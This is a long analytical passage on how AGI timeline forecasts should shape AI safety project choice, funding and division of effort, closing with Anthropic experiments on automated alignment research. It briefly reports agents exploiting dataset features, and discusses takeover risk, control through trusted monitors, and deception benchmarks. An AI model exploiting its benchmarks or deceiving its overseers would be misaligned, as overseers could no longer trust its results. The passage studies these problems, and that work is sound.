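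These calculations are illustrative, because Jurkovic gave a median rather than a full distribution and the constant yearly risk is an added assumption. The two forecasts also concern different events, and only Jurkovic's assumes that nobody slows AI down. With a 20% chance of a slowdown lasting more than five years, the one-year project would keep 66% of its value and the five-year project 25%, and the multiple would fall from 9 to 2.6.

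### Why the tail matters more than the median

A constant yearly risk implies that if superintelligence had still not arrived by 2032, the risk for the following year would be as high as it is today. After several uneventful years, most people would instead conclude that the risk had been lower than they feared. A simple curve in which the yearly risk falls over time is S(d) = 1 / (1 + d/1.25), which also reaches 50% at 15 months but has a much longer tail.

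With this curve, a one-year project keeps 56% of its value, almost the same as before, but a five-year project keeps 20% instead of 6%. The share kept by the one-year project is now 2.8 times that of the five-year project, down from 9 times, and 5 times that of a ten-year project, down from 147 times.

The tail can also be shorter. If AI research is about to speed itself up, the yearly chance of AGI arriving should rise for a while. Suppose it rises in proportion to the time elapsed, with the median still at 15 months. A one-year project then keeps 64% of its value, while a five-year project has about one chance in 65,000 of being finished in time. Two people whose median is early 2028 can therefore agree almost exactly about the value of one-year projects but differ by a factor of thousands on the chance that a five-year project, such as a book, will be finished in time.

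Taking other forecasters seriously lengthens the tail, so Ord's first premise matters in practice even for people with short timelines. Someone who is 90% confident in the constant-risk forecast but gives Ord's a 10% chance of being right should expect a five-year project to keep about 14% of its value, which halves the multiple to 4.5. The remaining doubt has this much effect because almost all the value of slow work lies in futures that are unlikely under the favoured forecast.

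Some published forecasts give AGI a real chance of arriving very early but also allow that it could take decades. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The table compares this with the other forecasts, assuming the risk of arrival is constant between the dates each forecaster gave. Both multiples are relative to a one-year project.

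| Forecast and event | In time after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Multiple for a 5-year project | Multiple for a 10-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026: transformative AI | 97% | 80% | 57% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Alexander, June 2026: 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 83% | 61% | 46% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026: top-expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | 90% | 45% | 26% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
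| 15-month median, long tail: superintelligence without a slowdown | 56% | 20% | 11% | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 15-month median, constant risk: the same event | 57% | 6% | 0.4% | 9.2 | 147 |

Alexander gave a one-year project a higher chance of being too late than Kokotajlo did, but his multiple is lower because he put less risk on the next four years. Kokotajlo was one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, yet on his March distribution a five-year project had to be only about twice as good as a one-year project. Lifland and colleagues reported in November that his forecast had since moved much earlier, so the row shows what a distribution of that shape implies, not his current view.

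Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best about half the time after they consider them. He notes that the best option is often several times better than the second best. An advantage of three or four times is enough to justify a five-year project in every row except the last. For a ten-year project, it is clearly enough only in the first two rows and is close to break-even on Kokotajlo's March forecast. Ord's guess also accounts for other reasons to favour early work, mainly that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later.

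### When late or partial work still counts

The formula assumes that a project is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. Ord expects only that plans maturing after that will probably be badly disrupted. If late work keeps a fraction r of its value, then S(d), the chance of finishing in time, becomes S(d) + r × (1 − S(d)) in the formula. With r at one fifth, the multiple in the constant-risk case falls from 9 to 2.6. The multiple can never exceed 1/r, however near the deadline, because even a project certain to be late keeps a fraction r of its value.

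Whether late work keeps a fifth of its value or none depends on the project. A proof about how agents form goals remains true after AGI arrives, and *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems could continue such work, but a campaign to shape a law is worth nothing if the law no longer constrains anybody.

Work can also lose its value before AI transforms the world if the point of no return on Mowshowitz's list comes first. If companies need six months to adopt a safety method, a one-year project takes 18 months to have an effect. In the constant-risk case, this lowers its chance of being in time from 57% to 44%. Anyone who counts only the time to publication will overestimate the value of both fast and slow projects.

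A second assumption is that the whole payoff comes at the end. Suppose instead that a five-year project delivers a fifth of its value each year. In the constant-risk case, its expected value rises from 6% to 25% of the full amount, and the multiple falls from 9 to 2.3. If half the value comes in the final year and the rest is spread evenly over the first four, the multiple is about 3. On Ord's distribution, spreading the value evenly over the five years reduces the multiple only from 1.2 to 1.1.

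A team that stops every year to write up something usable spends less time on the main problem. Even if this reduced the project's total value by a fifth, it would be well worth doing in the constant-risk case, where expected value would rise from 6% to 20%. On Ord's numbers it would be a mistake, because expected value would fall from 80% to 71%. A doctoral student who expects AGI soon should therefore prefer a series of papers that are each useful separately, even if the thesis suffers, but a student with Ord's timeline has much less reason to do so.

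For a project already under way, only the time left to finish it matters. An author four years into a five-year book should compare it with other one-year projects, which in the constant-risk case have the same 57% chance of being finished in time. If switching means spending six months finding and learning something else that then takes a year, the replacement has a 44% chance. Even on a very short timeline, the replacement would have to be about 1.3 times as valuable as the book to justify switching.

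### Projects whose value depends on the date

The formula also assumes V is the same whether AI arrives just after the project ends or 20 years later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives counterexamples. Investing in the companies that now lead AI is most valuable if timelines are short, because over a longer period their valuations may crash or rivals may overtake them. Strategies that are slow to produce results, such as outreach to high-school students, are most valuable if timelines are long.

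Ord's example of slow growth is Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 for people who pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members. If transformative AI had arrived in 2014, the organisation would have been in time by the formula's standard but would have had only a small part of its eventual effect.

Suppose, for example, that a five-year project to build a movement is worth 1 if AI arrives between five and ten years from now, and 3 if it arrives later. On Ord's distribution, the project's expected value is about 1.9, compared with 0.8 if its value stayed at 1. If the risk of arrival is constant and the median is 15 months, the same growth raises the expected value only from 0.063 to 0.070, because AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years. Compounding growth therefore increases the disagreement between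 people who differ on the chance of late arrival, since it most strengthens the case for long projects among those who already favour them.

A ten-year project can also lose value because the world changes before it finishes, even if it finishes years before transformative AI arrives. Ord writes that by 2035 there might be another US president, other leading companies and perhaps a strong Chinese chip industry that export controls helped to create. Nine years before his essay, large language models did not exist. A detailed proposal for regulating today's companies may be out of date by 2035. Ord therefore wants people who take long timelines seriously to rely less on the specifics of today's world, and to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI came late.

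### AGI and superintelligence as separate deadlines

Some slow research is meant for a later and more dangerous kind of AI than the first AGI. In a comment on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, the researcher David Manheim argued that superintelligence may still be far off even if an early form of AGI arrives soon, and that aligning the AGI might not solve the risks from superintelligence. He thought people treated the scenario they considered most likely as certain, and so undervalued research that would be very useful in some others.

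A long gap between AGI and superintelligence would change the calculation a great deal. Suppose the median time to the first AGI is 15 months and the median gap after it is five years, each with constant risk. A five-year project aimed at superintelligence then has about a 65% chance of being in time, and the multiple falls to 1.5. A short gap helps much less. If superintelligence follows AGI by exactly six months, fast and slow projects both become more likely to be in time by the same proportion, so the multiple remains 9.

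Nobody has observed such a gap, and forecasters expect very different ones. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build AI that can do everything else. A toy model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity happens. Manheim's point applies to forecasts of AI that can do most knowledge work, such as Alexander's, but not to Jurkovic's median, which is already for superintelligence. Adding a gap to that median would count the same years twice.

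A project's deadline may also depend on its purpose. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander distinguishes the arrival of AI able to do most knowledge work from its use in those jobs, and thinks that regulation accounts for much of the chance that adoption takes more than three years. Research on unemployment could therefore be finished years after AGI arrives and still be in time, but research on keeping an AGI from seizing power could not.

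### Which disagreements are about the distribution

Suppose two people agree that a certain book would do four times as much good as a one-year project if both were finished in time. The book is clearly the better choice on Ord's timeline, but clearly the worse one if the median is 15 months and the risk is constant. The two people would choose the same project if they agreed on how likely AGI is to arrive after the first year. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a similar argument in his side of *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He thinks that people trying to reduce existential risk overemphasise plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years, and he tries to change their priorities by showing that AGI isn't extremely likely to come that soon.

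Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on every probability. In reply to the case for long-horizon research, the commenter Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines make it about 10 times less useful. This is close to the multiple of 9, but much of the reasoning is different. Charbel-Raphaël doubts that theoretical work on agents is heading in the right direction, worries that a flawed theory could mislead the AI systems that inherit it, and thinks the same hours would do more good in empirical safety work or governance. A later median date for AGI would not resolve the doubts about the theory.

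Ord notes that people worried about AI say the world could be transformed within a few years, while more conservative people say 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true under his own probability distribution, so two people who make them may have the same forecast and differ only in how much weight they think the early years deserve.

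## Whether early arrival deserves extra weight, and how a field should divide its effort

A forecast gives the probability of each arrival date, but the same effort may do much more good if AGI arrives on one date than on another. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and an 80% chance of arriving in the 2040s, and that a year of work would reduce the risk of catastrophe five times as much in the early case. Preparing for 2027 then has the higher expected value (0.2 × 5 = 1.0, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8), even though the later arrival is more likely.

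Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. It depends on the work as well as the date. A five-year project has almost no leverage if AI arrives in two years. Oscar Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities of different timelines than to leverage.

### Reasons to favour early arrival, and the replies

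If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each of them matters more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave about $9 million to the field in 2017, while a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million in 2025. If that growth of about 60% a year continues, someone who joins in 2035 will be one of a very large number of people in the field. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord accepts that this makes direct work more valuable now, and he thinks that in some cases the effect is larger than the loss from possibly finishing too late.

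But resources also grow for whoever waits. In Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill put the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money, at 10–25% a year. At that rate, an early investment would grow to between two and six times its size over the eight years between arrival in 2027 and arrival in 2035. The field would grow too, though. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, turning one hour of work now into four hours later gains nothing when the field is also four times as large. Growth therefore favours later scenarios mainly for people whose own resources will grow faster than the field's, such as the many safety workers whom Delaney describes as still junior and rising fast. It favours early scenarios if governments and companies also start working on the risk,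 because total effort then grows faster than the safety community's own.

Early arrival is also easier to plan for. Ord expects the world of 2028 to look much like today's, whereas anyone planning for 2045 has to guess who will govern, which companies will lead and how AI will work. But if AGI arrives in 2045, people will understand the problem much better by then. Taylor and MacAskill observe that researchers have publicly analysed some threats, such as coups carried out with AI, in depth only in the last few years. Together, these points suggest making detailed plans now for early arrival, and preparing for late arrival with work that is useful in many futures, such as training people and improving theory.

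Delaney adds that people who prepare for early AI have time to make a new plan if it comes late, whereas people who prepare for late AI can't recover the time if it comes early. Delaney's reservation is that some long-term work, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end. How much a delay matters depends on the work. Postponing the start of a ten-year research programme from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029 moves its completion from 2036 to 2039. If the programme pays off only at the end, the delay does harm only if AI arrives between those dates. A movement growing at 20% a year loses more, because starting three years late leaves it only 58% as large at every later date as it would otherwise have been. The option to switch plans is therefore a good reason to postpone fixed-length projects, but not work that depends on growth.

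The remaining argument is that early arrival would be more dangerous, which many people expect because society will be less prepared. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and leads to catastrophe 30% of the time, while later arrival does so only 5% of the time. Early arrival then accounts for six of the ten percentage points of total risk. Delaney suggests that, for someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely overall, the typical catastrophe might come at about the 20th percentile of their timeline, which is the date by which they think there is a 20% chance that AI will have arrived.

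A high risk deserves extra effort only if that effort can reduce it. In the logistic model that Delaney refers to, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. A little extra effort raises a chance q in proportion to q × (1 − q), which is largest when q is 50%. If people have a 60% chance of coming through early arrival and a 95% chance of coming through late arrival, the same effort does about five times as much good in the early case (0.24 against 0.0475). If the chances are 5% and 50%, it does about five times as much good in the late case. People who agree that early arrival is more dangerous can therefore disagree about which case deserves more effort. Those who consider early arrival nearly hopeless should put their effort where success is possible, which Delaney calls "playing to your outs", a term from card games for planning around the draw that would win.

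Jeffrey Ladish's *When you plan according to your AI timelines* (2023) estimated that in more than 80% of the futures where people succeed in building aligned AGI, they will first have gained more than five extra years, either by agreeing to hold off or by solving alignment in a limited way. Ladish therefore planned for somewhat longer timelines, but said the urgency remained, because in most of these futures the extra years exist only because somebody secured them. At least some people therefore have to do the early work that makes the later work possible.

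### How far to lean

Delaney finds the case for giving early arrival extra weight slightly stronger than the case against, and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timeline. In Ord's March forecast, that is about 2033, five years before his median. If the median is 15 months away and the risk of arrival is constant, the 30th percentile is only about seven months before the median. The extra weight therefore matters more in practice for people with broad timelines than for those who already expect AI very soon. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all dates.

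A commenter on the Forum copy of Forethought's *Broad Timelines* agreed with Ord that the range of possible dates is wide, but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Besides making most of the arguments above, the commenter argued that people think more realistically about problems that are close, and that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if timelines are long, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if they are short.

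Some of this disagreement is about dates, since a 50% chance within five years is much higher than Ord's 20%. Ord does not reject the rest of the argument. He told Wiblin in the interview that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. His essay recommends putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify. The commenter took most seriously the counterargument that much of the work should aim at making the future better rather than merely preventing disaster, and that such work may have more leverage if AI comes late.

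### The Forethought note

Taylor and MacAskill developed that counterargument in detail in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note for Forethought. They compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and set aside how likely each one is. Full automation is not the same as transformative AI, but they expect rapid progress after it, especially in the 2027 scenario.

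In that scenario one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, mainly through better software, and capabilities jump quickly. Governments and most industries have made little use of AI, and there is no binding international agreement. The safety community is fairly rich from its investments but has no time to spend most of the money. In the 2035 scenario the US probably still leads, though China might, and AI at least as capable as early 2026 systems has been spreading through the economy for a decade. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, so there may be time to put many human-level AI workers on safety before much more capable systems exist.

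Let p be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and v the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale where a takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. The expected value of the future is p × v. People can improve it in two ways:

takeover impact = (increase in p) × v

trajectory impact = p × (increase in v)

Reducing the chance that an AI seizes power raises p. Preventing people from using AI to carry out a coup, or improving how societies reason and debate, raises v. The usual case for giving short timelines extra weight is based only on how much people can increase p. But reducing takeover risk by a percentage point is worth more in scenarios where the surviving civilisation would do well.

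Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the future after avoiding takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and 55–90% more than in the 2045 scenario. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do so, but they doubt that funders could, because money is harder to spend quickly. Overall, they think work against takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, nearer two for direct workers and nearer ten for funders.

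Trajectory impact favours later dates. More years allow more safety research, and Taylor and MacAskill expect slower progress after automation on long timelines. This should make survival more likely, partly because many safety methods use weaker, trusted AI systems to watch stronger ones, and those methods work badly if the stronger systems improve too fast. However, current systems come to understand human values well by learning from human writing, and a later method of building AI might lack this advantage. Taylor and MacAskill are also unsure whether people could increase v more on long timelines, because people would understand the problems better but might have less influence, especially if a government or a Chinese company led the field. They tentatively advise people doing this kind of work to focus on dates such as 2045.

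### Where the estimates come from

The appendix to the Forethought note estimates v by multiplying four probabilities. Each is conditional on people having avoided an AI takeover and the failures in the rows above it. The appendix defines extreme concentration of power as fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources. It counts values as good enough if careful reflection would lead the people who hold them to a near-best future. The last row covers people fixing their values too early, harmful ideas spreading, and groups with different values failing to reach agreements that would benefit them all.

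| Probability | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or agreement | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
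| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

For the 2027 scenario in the top row, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage, with about a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power follows. The total risk of such concentration is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, leaving a 76% chance of avoiding it. Taylor expects later dates to make a US coup less likely but Chinese dominance more likely, so the middle date comes out best.

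Two of the products above differ from those in the note. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14, and MacAskill's multiply to 0.042, but the note gives 0.043. With these corrections, the future is worth about 60–75% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, instead of 55–90% more. The order of the scenarios does not change.

The larger weakness is that the result depends mostly on the least supported figures. In Taylor's numbers, moving from 2027 to 2035 raises the chance of avoiding concentrated power by 5% in relative terms and slightly lowers the chance of avoiding other catastrophes. Better values add 14% and better reflection adds 10%. Without the rows for values and reflection, the advantage of the 2035 scenario over the 2027 scenario shrinks from about 30% to 4% for Taylor, and from over 50% to 6% for MacAskill. Taylor calls the numbers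 in every row but the first "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the last row. Their estimates of how good the future will be in the 2027 scenario also differ almost fivefold, although this doesn't affect the comparison between dates.

Taylor and MacAskill initially expected the value of the future to be highest on long timelines, but changed their minds when they considered how much influence China might gain. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. They mainly want readers to accept that v belongs in the calculation. That point is sound, but the size of the effect is modest compared with the disagreement about dates. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 at 35–65%, while Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within three years at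 about 10%. These forecasts concern different events, but the gap between them could easily outweigh a 30–50% difference in the value of the future.

### Why diminishing returns favour a mix

Even a field that knew the probability and leverage of each scenario exactly would not have reason to put all its effort into the best one. In the version of the volcano example that Ord gave Wiblin, a town faces an eruption that may come within one year or after ten or more. A year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. The first plan is very valuable, but by the tenth, another plan adds almost nothing. If the town makes only evacuation plans and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have spent building the earthworks.

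AI safety may have similar diminishing returns, since the first people to prepare for a scenario can take its best opportunities. Logarithmic returns are a simple way to model this, because each doubling of effort then adds the same amount of good. If x is the share of effort aimed at a scenario, the expected good is:

probability × leverage × ln(x)

Additional effort on a scenario does good at a rate of probability × leverage / x, where x is the share of effort the scenario already receives. If this rate is higher for one scenario than another, the field gains by moving effort to the scenario with the higher rate. The best division makes the rates equal, so each scenario's share is proportional to its probability times its leverage. The table shows a case in which early arrival is the least likely outcome but has twice the leverage of the others.

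| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share with logarithmic returns | Share with constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 33% | 0% |
| Middle | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 100% |
| Late | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 25% | 0% |

With constant returns, where the hundredth person does as much good as the first, all the effort goes to the scenario with the highest product, so a small change in an estimate can redirect all of it. If the leverage of early arrival were 2.6 instead of 2, its product would be 0.52 and all the effort would move from the middle scenario to the early one. With logarithmic returns, the early scenario's share would rise only from 33% to 39%.

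A mix also reduces the harm from errors. If the field ignored leverage and divided its effort 20/50/30, in line with the probabilities, it would do as much good as a perfectly divided field with 5% fewer resources. If it put 80% into early arrival and 10% into each of the others, the loss would be like losing about 40% of its resources. Avoiding an extreme division therefore matters more than estimating leverage precisely. A much higher probability of early arrival would still justify a large shift. With probabilities of 50, 30 and 20% and the same leverage, the best division would be 67/20/13.

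This result comes partly from using a logarithm, which makes zero effort on any scenario infinitely bad. The logarithm also doesn't account for minimum sizes. An institute may need 20 staff before it achieves anything, so a small field that split its effort among too many dates could end up with several groups that are all too small to be effective.

The model also counts each piece of work as useful in only one scenario, which the commenter who favoured short timelines denied. Suppose a quarter of the work aimed at early arrival is equally useful in each of the other two scenarios. The best share for early arrival then doubles from 33% to 67%, while the middle and late scenarios still receive as much useful work as before. If a quarter of the work aimed at late arrival helped in the other two, its share would double from 25% to 50%. How well work transfers between scenarios can therefore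 affect the best division of effort as much as a large change in the forecast. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree with the commenter. They expect direct work on short timelines to build a research community that could later turn to other problems, but they warn that some preparation for long timelines becomes less valuable if people postpone it.

### How the field divides its effort now

The best shares describe a whole field, so someone choosing a job or making a grant needs to know which scenario is getting too little effort. If the ideal division between early, middle and late arrival is 33/42/25 and the actual one is 60/30/10, one more person would do 4.5 times as much good preparing for late arrival as for early arrival. If the actual division is 10/40/50, one more person would do almost seven times as much good preparing for early arrival as for late arrival.

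Nobody appears to have published figures showing which of these is closer to the truth. Delaney says such an analysis would be interesting, and the spending totals that funders publish don't sort grants by the timeline they would suit. That leaves only conflicting impressions. Ord sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones. A reader of the Forum copy of the Forethought note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, likewise thought the community gave medium and long timelines too little priority, perhaps because of social biases.

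Another commenter, replying to Ord under the Forethought essay, had the opposite impression. This commenter thought that too many people try to solve alignment and too few try to delay AI, even though a near deadline makes a solution less likely. The commenter also thought that research on problems other than alignment usually assumes long timelines, and had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon. Both impressions could be accurate, because people can talk constantly about early arrival while doing work that would finish too late for it. A useful count would have to record when each project is expected to produce results, rather than when its staff expect AGI.

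### Who should prepare for which date

One person adds so little to the field's total effort that their own returns are close to constant, even when the field's returns diminish. A researcher who splits the week equally among three scenarios therefore usually does less good than one who chooses the scenario where their work counts most. Ord and Delaney both argue that specialisation makes sense even among people who share exactly the same forecast. Delaney and Forethought suggest the following division.

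| Who | Timeline to favour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies and people in key government posts | Very short | Delaney |
| Experienced people who can start work against AI takeover now | Short | Forethought |
| Funders of work against AI takeover | Close to 2035 | Forethought |
| People working on Chinese domestic policy or the policies of middle powers | Medium and long | Delaney |
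| People trying to improve the future after avoiding takeover | Long, such as 2045 | Forethought |
| High-school students | Longer | Delaney |

Delaney thinks US government policy matters on almost every timeline, but the value of other work can depend on when AGI arrives, even within one career. In Taylor and MacAskill's examples, supporting a candidate for a state office is more valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the winner may hold a more powerful office by then, while detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable if it arrives in 2027. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord similarly advises people who can achieve something now to continue, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over a decade not to give it up just because AI might arrive first.

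A reader of Delaney's post suggested going further, with a grid that gives each kind of work a rough leverage score on each timeline. The grid could show which work scores well on every timeline and, when compared with current effort, where the gaps are. The scores would be guesses, much like those in the Forethought appendix, but with logarithmic returns an imprecise division of effort loses little value, so even rough scores might help.

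### What funders were asking in late 2026

Funders have more reason than individuals to spread their effort, because a large enough funder can exhaust the best opportunities in any one scenario. Forethought advises funders to look towards 2035 because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, which leaves little time to found organisations or train staff. With more time, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers.

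Coefficient Giving's experience gives this some support. It planned to spend over $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff explain that shorter timelines led them to look for people who could fill critical gaps, because they had not received good applications to do so. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes this as active grantmaking, in which a grantmaker may, for example, write a proposal for an organisation that doesn't exist and pitch it to possible founders. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than the funder's other methods, and Coefficient Giving had to close an open call for proposals to make the change. Short timelines therefore increased the need for experienced staff, and money alone cannot provide them quickly.

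*We need unhobbled donors* draws a different lesson from the same shortage of time. It argues that existing donors should give early, because new organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies, and new donors may not be ready to give before the critical period. It adds that giving too soon does little harm compared with giving too late, and that more money may not even be useful by 2028 or 2029. This conflicts less with Forethought's advice than it seems to. A funder can aim at a later date and still spend early, since a grant made now to found an institution can help more in the 2035 scenario than money kept until 2034.

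Much more money was on its way, though not all of it will go to AI safety. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave depended on two companies listing their shares. In October, Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Anthropic had listed by late November. It had pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders had said they would give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

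Because so much of this wealth is shares in AI companies, its size depends on how AI develops. Austin Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) lists questions prepared for a strategy summit in October, with comments from about five people. Chen first asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who would have guessed higher, reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had estimated 10%. Chen also asked how exposed the field's funding was to such a loss, and suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's largest donors, had a great deal invested in AI.

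One reply to Chen suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less in that world. Forethought's reasoning suggests the opposite. Another comment on Chen's list noted that a crash would probably mean AI was much further from improving itself, and funders have more time to spend money well on longer timelines. AI shares would then be worth least when Forethought thinks money is most useful, and most in the 2027 scenario, when money is hardest to spend.

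A funder who accepts this reasoning should hold fewer AI shares than one who cares only about expected return. If a funder had $1 billion in AI shares, an 80% crash would leave $200 million. Moving half into unrelated assets beforehand would leave $600 million, but it would also give up half the gains if AI arrives early. This assumes the unrelated assets keep their value, and one commenter had heard Anthropic employees say that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy.

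## Leaving unfinished research for AI systems to complete

A ten-year theory programme could still be useful if AGI arrives after three years, provided that AI systems can do the remaining seven years of work in time. In April 2025, Vladimir Nesov argued for planning on such handoffs, in which people pass unfinished research to AI systems to continue, in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*. Nesov argues that all research adds to the directions people could give capable future AI researchers. Even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda could serve as a prompt. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

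Nesov thinks people can direct AI systems better in lines of research that people already understand, so partial progress is worth making in the last years or even months before AGI. This argument matters most for agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability and AI control (methods that stop an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong) have a better chance of being useful soon, so the case for working on them depends less on this argument.

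Ord's case for long projects depends on AI possibly arriving late. Nesov's does not, and would still hold if AGI were certain to arrive in 2028. But it needs five other things to be true:

- AI systems become good enough at research while people still have time to use them.
- Somebody with access to those systems sets them to work on this particular problem.
- Earlier human work makes the AI systems' research better than it would otherwise have been.
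- People can trust the results or check them.
- The benefit is larger than that of the best short-term work the same people could have done.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems can already do some alignment research, at least when a score shows whether they are making progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

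PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, in separate workspaces with a shared forum for findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

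The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it did not clearly improve the model. In the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, but they also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets the agents started with.

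A larger experiment in August went better. Anthropic had Claude work separately on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a model and tested it on public benchmarks. It closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. On deception it averaged 85%, compared with 20% for proposals by six experienced safety researchers. However, Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human one, and the humans had at most eight hours and no chance to test and revise their ideas.

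The methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Many plans for handing over alignment research to AI systems need a weaker model to help align a stronger one in this way.

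AI systems are now capable researchers on well-measured problems. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because the problem suits automation unusually well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the August experiment, likewise distinguishes its ten failures from problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, for which no existing benchmark can show whether a solution works. Agent foundations has more in common with the problems without such a benchmark.

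Both experiments also provide evidence on whether human groundwork helps. In April, the agents did much better when each was given a different starting direction, even though the directions were vague. Without them, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, although they still reached nearly three times the human score. When Wen and colleagues instead had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance, performance became much worse, because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. In August, the agents mostly refined methods from the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used a single published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

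This is decent evidence that AI systems doing research start from what humans have written, but weaker evidence for spending years on an unfinished theory. The directions that helped in April were short and loose, and somebody could write similar ones for agent foundations in an afternoon. The August agents used techniques that researchers had already developed and tested, which a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda cannot provide.

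### How well AI systems choose what to study

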